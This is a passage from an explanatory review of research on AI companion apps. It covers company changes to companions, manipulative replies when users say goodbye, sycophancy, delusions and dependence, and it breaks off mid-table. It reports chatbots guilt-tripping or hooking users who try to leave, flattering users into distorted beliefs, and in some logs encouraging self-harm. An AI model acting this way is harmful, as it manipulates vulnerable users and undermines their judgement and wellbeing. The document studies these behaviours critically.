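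The theory predicts that a companion's pleas will hold users longer the more attached they are, and that feeling responsible for the companion will help explain any loss of human contact, even after accounting for the comfort the companion gives. Neither prediction has been properly tested, but Knox and colleagues describe an experiment with a small robot that offers some support. People left the robot on more often when it fearfully objected to being turned off, and many of them gave compassion as a reason.

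### When a company changes the companion

A company's control over these relationships is easiest to see when it changes them. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted back the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Moderators of a Reddit forum for users posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Replika let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

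De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Before the change, the forums had about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. Afterwards they had 141 negative and 60 positive. The negative share had not risen at the same time of year in 2022, nor did it rise after a different Replika update that June, so the change very probably caused the reaction. However, people who post in a crisis are not typical users, and using a program to classify posts as sad or angry is not the same as diagnosing the people who wrote them.

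Two surveys in the same paper suggest why the reaction was so strong. Among 101 users recruited on Reddit, the average respondent felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a close relative. Another 120 rated how much they would mourn losing various things for good: 64 out of 100 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing Replika, so the difference was in grief more than annoyance. Both samples came from online communities of enthusiasts.

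OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 but restored it for paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Before withdrawing it again in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The company had since added settings for how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT should be. Some users were unpersuaded and called for petitions, TechRadar reported. Anyone who moved a companion to GPT-5.1, one of the models OpenAI had improved in response to users who preferred GPT-4o, soon lost that model too. It left ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

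Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, examined 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. The tone had been slowly improving before GPT-5, changed only slightly when it was released, and slowly worsened afterwards. One survey respondent, however, was pleased that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". A comparison of the two companies' changes, summarised by De Freitas, found stronger signs of sadness and poor mental health among Replika's users than among ChatGPT's.

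*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms. Reddit posts expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thinking immediately afterwards. On several measures, the increase was larger when the company had removed features that sustained the relationship or had given users little help with the transition. However, the study included changes other than shutdowns and complete loss of access only if users had objected to them, so it cannot show how often updates upset people.

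Grief at losing a companion shows that the bond was strong and that the company could break it. It does not show that the bond was bad for the user, any more than mourning a friend is evidence against the friendship. These cases also complicate criticism of the industry, because a regulator's concern for children prompted one change and the other replaced a model known for flattery. Companies will sometimes have to hurt attached users to protect them or others, but they can still choose how to do it. An experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, found that people felt less loss when they were warned in advance that an interaction would end.

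### Whether users write the relationship themselves

Companies can object that they only supply the software and that users create these relationships. The user picks the companion's name, sets the tone, decides what to confide and often writes the character.

The objection is strongest for characters made by users. Knox and colleagues found one on Character.AI called "possessive boyfriend". The company did not write the character, and the people who talk to it can read the label. But Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot display each character's popularity and reward users with in-app currency for making popular ones. If possessive characters hold attention, these rewards encourage people to make more of them. Platforms also supply the notifications, the paywall and the model that plays the character, so they shape the incentives and much of the behaviour even when users write the personality.

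General-purpose assistants raise a different difficulty because their makers did not sell them as companions. Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people in relationships with chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, and none had set out to start a romance. They had first used the chatbots for job applications, work advice, fiction or role-play. Many then put great effort into the relationship, writing standing instructions, keeping documents of shared memories, using "anchor words" to bring back a familiar personality, and sometimes moving the companion to another company's model. In an accompanying survey, 43 people rated their own influence on the relationship well above the AI company's.

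These people did much to shape their relationships, but several interviewees said the chatbot had made the first move, by confessing feelings or suddenly calling them "wife" or "husband". Much of their later work went into repairing what model updates and new safety rules had changed. The survey also found no significant difference between the company's influence and the companion's, as one would expect if the company's choices reach users through the companion's behaviour.

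OpenAI may have had little reason at first to expect that people would fall in love with ChatGPT. But by August 2025 it had restored a model partly because subscribers missed the model's warmth, and it later sold products with a warmth setting. From then on, OpenAI could foresee that its choices about tone would affect users' attachments, even though most customers used the product for other things. Users and companies both shape these relationships, and a company should be accountable for its part.

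### Persuasion, dark patterns and manipulation

A company designs a relationship even when it makes a companion patient and good-humoured, so designing one is not wrong in itself. Distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable influence requires some terms.

Persuasion offers someone a reason, which may be emotional, that they can weigh and reject. When a companion reminds a user that her sister will be sad if she misses the birthday party, the sister's sadness is real and bears on the decision.

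Rauh and colleagues adopt a definition of a dark pattern as an interface that changes users' options or information in a way that benefits the designer at the expense of users' welfare, whether or not the designer intended it.

Manipulation is a way of getting someone to act through an emotion, a habit or a false belief that gives them no good reason to act. If a companion falsely writes that it will be lonely when the user logs off, the user may stay even though the message gives them no good reason to.

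Dark patterns and emotional manipulation often overlap, but either can occur without the other. A tiny cross next to a huge "subscribe" button is a dark pattern that involves little emotional manipulation. A companion that shames a user into taking her medicine manipulates her for her own benefit, so the shaming isn't a dark pattern. Neither definition requires intent, so both can apply to a message that no person wrote. Whether the company chose the message, foresaw it or merely kept it affects how much blame the company deserves, but not whether the user was manipulated.

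*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) uses a narrower definition that researchers can apply to transcripts. A message is manipulative if it invokes a specific emotion after the user has clearly signalled that they want to leave, and tries to override that wish by exploiting emotional vulnerability. The paper focuses on goodbyes because they are the one moment when a user states what they want to do next.

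### How companions respond to a goodbye

People sometimes say goodbye to chatbots, but usually they don't. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". They found a farewell in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellness companion Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier laboratory study. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, passing 50% in the longest, so the most engaged users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

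The researchers then tested six popular apps, 200 times each. In each test, GPT-4o played the user for four messages, then the researchers sent a scripted farewell and recorded the app's reply. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
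| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. Across all 1,200 farewells, the share is 31%. The "real farewells" mentioned in the abstract came from the researchers' script, so the figures measure how the apps respond to a new user, not how often actual goodbyes get such a reply.

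The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a quarter of the five apps' replies would still count as manipulative without the ones that used this tactic, which could fairly be defended as something any friendly host would say ("You're leaving already?").

Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. But it differs from the other apps in too many ways for the comparison to show that its business model was the reason. Apps that carry advertising had both the highest rates, at PolyBuzz and Talkie, and the lowest rate among the five apps other than Flourish, at Chai. Chai had trained its chatbots on whether users kept talking. De Freitas and colleagues could not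 tell whether developers had written the behaviour into instructions or training had produced it.

To test whether the tactics work, they ran three experiments with a total of 3,458 American adults (3,300 according to the abstract). In the first, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. They could then press a prominent button to end the conversation or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines the results of these two experiments.

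| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intent to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure: "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
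| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than a neutral one. The hook produced the paper's most quoted result, up to 14 times more engagement after the goodbye. That ratio is large because people who received a neutral goodbye sent almost nothing. The hook added about three messages and a minute and a half.

The reasons people stayed matter more than the extra time. Statistical analysis linked the hook's effect to curiosity and, for all five tactics, linked anger to extra messages and words. Enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. This kind of analysis is fragile, because participants reported their feelings after the conversation. The remaining experiment, with 1,160 participants, gives firmer evidence. The hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not change enjoyment, and it worked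 equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Many people kept replying out of politeness. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read from the first experiment, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

Guilt explained none of the effect either, which seems to count against the theory of caregiving capture. Of the five messages, the one in which the chatbot said it existed solely for the user kept people for the shortest time. But these people had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and the theory predicts that pleas work better as people become more attached. A fair test would need people who have had a companion for months.

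The risk of losing customers might deter companies from the cruder manipulative tactics, since restraint, neglect and pressure all made people more inclined to quit. The hook kept people in the conversation longest without making them more inclined to quit, even though participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked only session length and cancellations would therefore have good reason to keep using it.

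### A clingy character and a polite goodbye

Suppose a user sets up a jealous, clingy character because she enjoys the drama. When she says goodnight, the character grabs her arm. The reply invokes an emotion after a clear farewell, but it is unclear whether it is an attempt to override her wish to leave, since she asked for a character who behaves this way. She may take it as she would a line in a play and log off happily.

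Her consent to the style does not automatically extend to its effect on her bedtime. If she stays up until two every night and wishes she didn't, the character is working against what Kleinberg and colleagues call the considered self. The company can respect both wishes by letting the character plead within the story, ending the session as soon as she closes it, sending nothing afterwards, and asking her at a calmer moment whether she wants to keep the trait.

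In the audit, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and some of these may have been possessive by design. A user who had chosen such a character might have welcomed a reply that the researchers counted as manipulative. That does not explain the results for Replika, where the researchers created a new companion each time and still found manipulation in 31% of replies.

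Suppose a companion answers a goodbye with "I enjoyed this". The message is emotional but does not ask the user to stay, so it does not meet the third part of De Freitas and colleagues' definition. It may still be untrue, and a user who believes it may come back tomorrow partly to avoid disappointing the companion. One such message is a courtesy, but a company would be manipulating users if it found that the line raised return visits because they falsely believed the companion looked forward to seeing them, and kept the line for that reason.

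Companies can avoid this without making their companions cold. In the first farewell experiment, the neutral reply wished people "a calm and peaceful day", and they left within 16 seconds on average.

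## Effects on users' judgement and agency

A companion can influence what users do even if they can leave it within seconds. Suppose a companion agrees all evening that a user's sister is selfish, and the next day the user cancels a visit to her. The companion may have affected how the user judged her, even though it did nothing to keep the user online.

### Agency, judgement and reliance

User agency is a person's capacity to form their own beliefs and aims and act on them, including by choosing to stop using a product. Judgement is the part of agency in which a person weighs evidence and reasons, including unwelcome ones, to decide what is true or what to do.

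A companion could weaken a user's judgement and agency in four ways. It could distort his beliefs, for example by confirming a groundless suspicion that a colleague is plotting against him. It could replace his values with its own verdicts, for example by telling him which of his friends are good people. It could make his decisions for him, including how to word a message to his wife. And it could make itself hard to leave, as companions do when they answer a goodbye by pleading with the user to stay or hinting at something he will miss.

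People with excellent judgement take advice all the time, so influence alone is not a sign of harm. To distinguish healthy reliance from harmful reliance, it helps to ask whether the user would endorse it on reflection, with an accurate idea of how the advice was produced, and whether they could do without it. A woman who asks an old friend whether to take a job can usually answer yes to both questions, because she knows the friend's blind spots, is glad she asked, and could have decided alone. A man who cannot reply to his girlfriend's texts until a chatbot has drafted his replies, and who wishes he could write them himself, would answer no to both.

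The answers can also conflict. A user with severe dyslexia may need a chatbot to manage his correspondence and be delighted to have one. His reliance isn't harmful, but it gives the company power over him, because he loses something important if the product changes. The question about endorsement also has a weakness, because a user whom a companion has convinced of something false will probably endorse relying on it. The endorsement therefore has to be informed, and a company cannot settle the matter by asking users whether they liked the advice.

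### What Anthropic found in conversations with Claude

The largest study of these effects comes from Anthropic, which examined its own product, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic when it came out.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the land is only scrub, pressure her into ranking the economy above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. These examples match the first three ways of weakening agency.

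The definition covers what happens to someone in a particular situation, which does not have to affect their lasting abilities. The woman who submits the wrong comment could still write a better one next time. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether months of use weaken a person's judgement.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe, for example, while regularly ruling on whether the user is a good person counts as moderate. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient standard on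 a four-level scale, since it counts moderate and severe ratings of the same conversation as agreement.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases each day. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

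About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. An average across all Claude conversations therefore understates the risk in the kind of conversation people have with a companion.

In these conversations, Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing too readily, and the most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling. It seldom invented facts. It also called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. In other conversations, it wrote complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Users had generally asked for the validation, judgements or messages they received, and they rarely pushed back.

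Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users seemed to recognise that they had acted against their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to return to tell the chatbot.

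Signs of actual disempowerment were more common when users were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Of the four factors the researchers examined, these two had the largest associations. The attachment result is the most relevant to companions, but it is only a correlation. Attached users may write more about their lives, which would make any regret easier to detect.

The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell well below average when users had acted against their values, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. People can notice that they regret sending a message, but they don't recognise a belief as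 false while they still hold it. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings would therefore discourage responses that lead to regretted messages, but reward those that lead to false beliefs.

A user's rating covers a whole conversation, however, and cannot show whether that user would have preferred a more independent reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a program of the kind Anthropic uses to score replies in training. They had it score replies to 360 invented prompts, and selecting the highest-scored ones barely changed the share of disempowering replies. Anthropic's training signal does not seem to have pushed Claude towards such replies, but it did little to discourage them.

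### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used randomised experiments to test whether a chatbot's agreement changes people's minds, which observing conversations cannot establish. They published the results in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Across three sets of queries, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set came from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. It contained 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

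The three experiments involved 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. All participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much sycophancy changed these ratings.

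| What participants did | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a quarrel; the reply was warm or machine-like | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined a quarrel; they were told the reply came from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Discussed their own conflict in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew more about the situation than the chatbot did. A 10% drop, about half a point on a seven-point scale, is modest, but it followed a single conversation.

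Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Neither a warm tone nor whether the advice was said to come from a person or an AI made a significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling users that they are talking to an AI is therefore unlikely to protect them from these effects. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, which is a concern when people consult a chatbot as a neutral outsider.

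Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest an explanation in an earlier version of the paper. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. A user could come away more certain simply because the conversation left out the other person's side.

The experiments measured intentions, so they do not show how many people actually apologised. They also compared two chatbots without a control group that used neither. Part of the gap could be because the non-sycophantic chatbot made people more willing to repair the relationship, which would be evidence in favour of well-designed AI advice. Either way, a company's choice between the two designs affects how its users intend to treat other people.

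### Chatbots and delusions

The most serious concern about sycophancy is that it reinforces delusions, which are beliefs that a person keeps despite clear evidence against them. News reports often call these cases "AI psychosis". According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), most involve delusions but not the hallucinations or disordered thought that psychosis can also include.

Researchers have proposed that delusions grow in a loop. The user mentions a strange idea, the chatbot validates it, the user becomes more convinced, and the next message goes further. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the validation might be so persuasive. Fluent language leads people to perceive a mind behind it, much as they see faces in clouds. A user who perceives a mind may treat the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion, even though it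 largely repeats the user's own. In the Claude study, some users who believed they were being persecuted took each confirmation as further proof.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* is the most detailed record of such cases. It covers 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. Conversations went on for more than twice as long on average after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest. Affection may have prolonged the conversations, or users who were already absorbed may have become affectionate.

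The chatbots also handled crises inconsistently. The logs contained 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

All 19 people were in the study because something had gone wrong. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether other users' long conversations with GPT-4o were just as flattering but did no harm.

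In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) studied 185 reports of harm submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group. Relatives, partners or friends submitted about half of them. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. More than half of the 185 reports mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, and four described a suicide. A third of the users had a previous psychiatric diagnosis, but only 6% had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder.

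These reports are only a warning sign, and Morrin and colleagues present them that way. The accounts are unverified and come from people who already blamed a chatbot. The clinicians often disagreed about whether a brief description amounted to a delusion. The two studies are not fully independent, since some of the 19 chat logs came through the same support group.

Reported harm began most often between April and September 2025. That period starts with the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the introduction of memory across ChatGPT conversations. But chatbot use was growing at the time, fewer than half of the reports gave a date, and the survey opened in August, so people would have been most likely to report recent harm.

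OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This is the closest available figure to a base rate, but it includes people who were already ill and used ChatGPT for the same reasons as everyone else. No study has yet established how many people became ill, or more ill, because of the chatbot.

A reply that validates a delusion is also weaker evidence of harm than it looks. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points out that the obvious alternative, contradicting the delusion, often doesn't work. Showing that a reply made someone worse requires comparing its effect with what another reply would have done. A company can still be at fault for a plainly dangerous reply, such as one that helps a user to hurt themselves, even if it is unclear how the delusion began.

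### Whether the findings apply to companion apps

Almost all of this evidence concerns general-purpose assistants. Sharma and colleagues studied only Claude, and Cheng and colleagues tested general models and a chatbot built for the experiment. Of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 68% involved ChatGPT, 8% involved Character.AI and only one involved Replika. These differences mostly reflect how many people use each product, so they do not show that Replika is safer than the others.

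The findings still matter for companionship because most people who use AI for company use an assistant. In the same 185 reports, companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, at 20%.

The effects could be stronger or weaker in dedicated companion apps. Users of these apps are often deeply attached, and in Claude's conversations attachment was associated with more signs of disempowerment. But people who role-play with a fictional character may be less likely to ask it for advice about major decisions, such as whether to leave a spouse, or to believe its answer. The experiments on advice suggest that an affectionate tone is not the main danger, since a companion can be warm and still ask how the other person in a conflict sees it.

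### The correction that friends provide

Some companions offer support whatever the user does. In *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that this deprives users of valuable accountability. By "accountability" they mean users answering for their own conduct, as friends do to one another, rather than companies answering to an outside body.

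Lange and colleagues argue that friends' support is partly conditional. A friend who sees someone drinking too much, insulting a waiter or planning something cruel will object, and may keep their distance if it continues. The objection shows the person how their behaviour looks to others, and the risk to the friendship gives them a reason to change. A companion that stays equally warm whatever the user does provides neither that outside view nor that reason to change. Lange and colleagues also worry that users will come to expect people to be just as accommodating.

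Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the claim that one-sided validation makes people less inclined to correct themselves. The overall harm to a user depends on who else they talk to. A flattering chatbot probably does little harm to someone with several frank friends. But Sharma and colleagues found that in about a quarter of the conversations showing moderate or severe dependence on Claude, the user's other sources of support had collapsed, so a chatbot's agreement may be the only reaction those users get.

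Lange and colleagues propose three responses to bad conduct. The companion could become cooler and less talkative, refuse a request, or discourage the user by giving a reason to reconsider. They recommend starting gently and regard discouragement as more paternalistic than the other two.

A companion that discourages a behaviour by giving reasons seems to respect the user's agency more than one that turns cold, because the user can weigh a reason and reject it. A companion has no hurt feelings, so turning cold to make someone behave comes close to the manipulation that other companions use to make people stay. Lange and colleagues suggest a cooler tone for users who show signs of unhealthy attachment. The distress of Replika users when their companions suddenly changed in 2023 suggests that such a shift in tone could be cruel.

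Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that mentors and therapists earn trust partly by saying things people don't want to hear. They want AI companies to offer at least one widely available mode designed for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would have to justify its objections, and the user could overrule it. Giving users this control avoids most of the paternalism, but people who badly need to be challenged may keep choosing the concierge.

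### The case against steering users

Companions can also strengthen agency. A woman who dreads telling her father she is leaving the family business can practise with a companion that plays him, hear how her words sound and try again. A man who finds it hard to name what he feels may write it down for a chatbot before he can say it to his wife. If they then have the conversation themselves, most people would endorse that kind of reliance. But companions weaken agency if they write the message and the user sends it unread.

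Direct evidence of benefit is strongest for chatbots built as treatment. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a randomised trial of American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. The symptoms of those who used a therapy chatbot improved significantly more than the symptoms of those on a waiting list. The trial does not show that the chatbot was better than other help, or that a companion designed for entertainment would do as well.

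Results for ordinary advice are less encouraging. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from an AI but their well-being did not improve. This weakens the argument that the advice must be good for people because they are willing to take it, though it is not evidence of harm. Greater confidence is not clearly a benefit either, since the participants who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were also more confident, and some of them were probably wrong.

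The objection to steering users is stronger than the evidence that it helps them. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI which substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good. If a woman describes a controlling husband, and her companion keeps asking her to consider his point of view because its developers want to encourage reconciliation, it would be failing her. Cheng and colleagues treat a lower willingness to repair relationships as a harm, which is reasonable for quarrels where outsiders agreed that the person was at fault. But a chatbot given only one side of a quarrel cannot determine whether it is one of those.

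An AI companion can avoid flattery and still leave decisions to the user, for example by saying what it doesn't know and asking what the other person involved might say. Sharma and colleagues make an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come first.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written about agency

Two of the largest developers now address these questions in the documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organising it around five values, one of which is human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and the revision adds default behaviours for doing so. The foundational value,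 however, is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the old and new versions of the Model Spec similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. Companionship produces many of these. For example, if a user tells ChatGPT always to take her side, the instruction is better evidence of what she wants at that moment than of what matters to her.

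The Model Spec also lets other developers direct their own applications within OpenAI's boundaries. A company that builds a companion on an OpenAI model might instruct it to be devoted and agreeable, and developers can ordinarily change defaults.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, deals with reliance more directly. Its test is whether a person would, on reflection, endorse relying on Claude. For example, someone may be happy to leave a coding project to Claude and not want to learn how to do it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while also helping them find other support in their life. The constitution says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, so that people return because they benefit and not out of compulsion. It also says Claude should respect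 people's choices even when Claude would choose differently.

This is a sensible standard for companions, but Claude has to guess from the conversation what a person would endorse, and a user who has adopted a false belief will give misleading signs. The disempowerment study cannot show whether Claude meets the standard, because its conversations took place the month before Anthropic published the constitution. Anthropic could find out by running the same analysis on more recent conversations.

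## Dependence and contact with other people

Someone who would once have endorsed relying on a chatbot may not endorse it a year later, because people sometimes keep seeking a thing after it has stopped doing much for them. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but in gambling and drug addiction a person can crave the next bet or dose more while enjoying it less.

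Emotional dependence on an AI companion is a need for it that persists even when the user enjoys it less or gains nothing from it. Frequent use alone doesn't qualify. A widower who talks to a companion every evening and looks forward to it is not dependent by this definition. A man who finds the conversations dull but feels uneasy all night if he misses one probably is.

People in good marriages also go on wanting each other after the excitement fades. Kirk and colleagues point out that attachment in a healthy relationship deepens as the novelty wears off, and that the relationship continues to benefit both people. To tell dependence from ordinary attachment, researchers therefore have to measure what users gain from a companion as well as how much they want it.

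Social displacement occurs when a user gives an AI companion time or attention that would otherwise have gone to other people. An hour with a companion displaces social contact if the user would otherwise have phoned a friend, but not if they would have watched television.

### Loneliness, contact and well-being

Loneliness, social contact and well-being are different things, though debates about companions often treat them as one. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, define loneliness as an unpleasant gap between the social connection people have and the connection they want. By this definition, someone content with little company isn't lonely, even if they see fewer people than someone who is lonely. Social contact is how many people someone sees and for how long. Well-being is broader than either, and researchers usually measure it with questions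 about mood, anxiety and satisfaction with life.

An AI companion can affect loneliness, contact with other people and happiness differently. Suppose a student stays in with her companion instead of going to a party. She may feel less lonely that night, see fewer people that month, and be no more or less happy by the end of term. The company's claim that its product relieves loneliness and a critic's claim that it keeps people at home could both be true.

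An AI companion that relieves loneliness may reduce a user's contact with other people, because loneliness prompts people to seek company. But the relief could also give a shy person the confidence to go out, and only evidence can settle which happens more often.

### Four weeks with warm and cold chatbots

The best evidence on wanting and liking comes from Kirk and colleagues. After their survey, the 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a parallel study, another 1,506 adults had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later, bringing the total to 3,534.

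The researchers used a steering vector to control how relationship-seeking the chatbot's replies were. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works out the next word. The steering vector is a direction in those numbers that separates relationship-seeking replies, with their simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment, from formal, distant ones. Adding the vector to the model's calculations makes its replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder. The researchers could also add half as much to test intermediate levels.

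The researchers made five steered versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, at settings of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. Written instructions could have produced similar personalities, but users can persuade a chatbot to abandon its instructions. In tests where a simulated user asked for a change of style, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models hardly changed.

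Each participant was randomly assigned a version of the chatbot and a topic, either personal matters or British government policy. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations was also randomized. The main results compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm models and partly because they grew to like the cold ones. They did not find the warm models more helpful at any stage.

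Measures of wanting showed the opposite pattern. Each Friday, participants rated their separation distress, meaning how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm models. It rose over the month with every version, but faster with the warm ones. Participants who had talked to a warm model also became about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

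Participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and that decline was also faster with the warm models, so this doesn't look like ordinary attachment with a growing bond.

Some of the evidence on wanting is weaker. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so the distress may not have built steadily. Before the researchers shut the servers down, participants could spend a few extra minutes saying goodbye. 44% did, but the warm models as a group did not lead to significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

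Four weeks of talking to a warm model brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health. The researchers combined answers to standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Neither score differed significantly between warm and cold models. For emotional health, the estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores typically vary). Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small, so the trial was large enough to rule out even a small average effect of warmth over four weeks.

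Participants who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, while those who discussed politics seemed to have improved. This suggests that people who had personal conversations with a chatbot missed a small benefit they could have had from other conversations, but were not harmed outright. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-session study, so that comparison is less reliable.

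#### What the "number needed to harm" means

The researchers also estimated whether each participant's wanting and liking had risen or fallen over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
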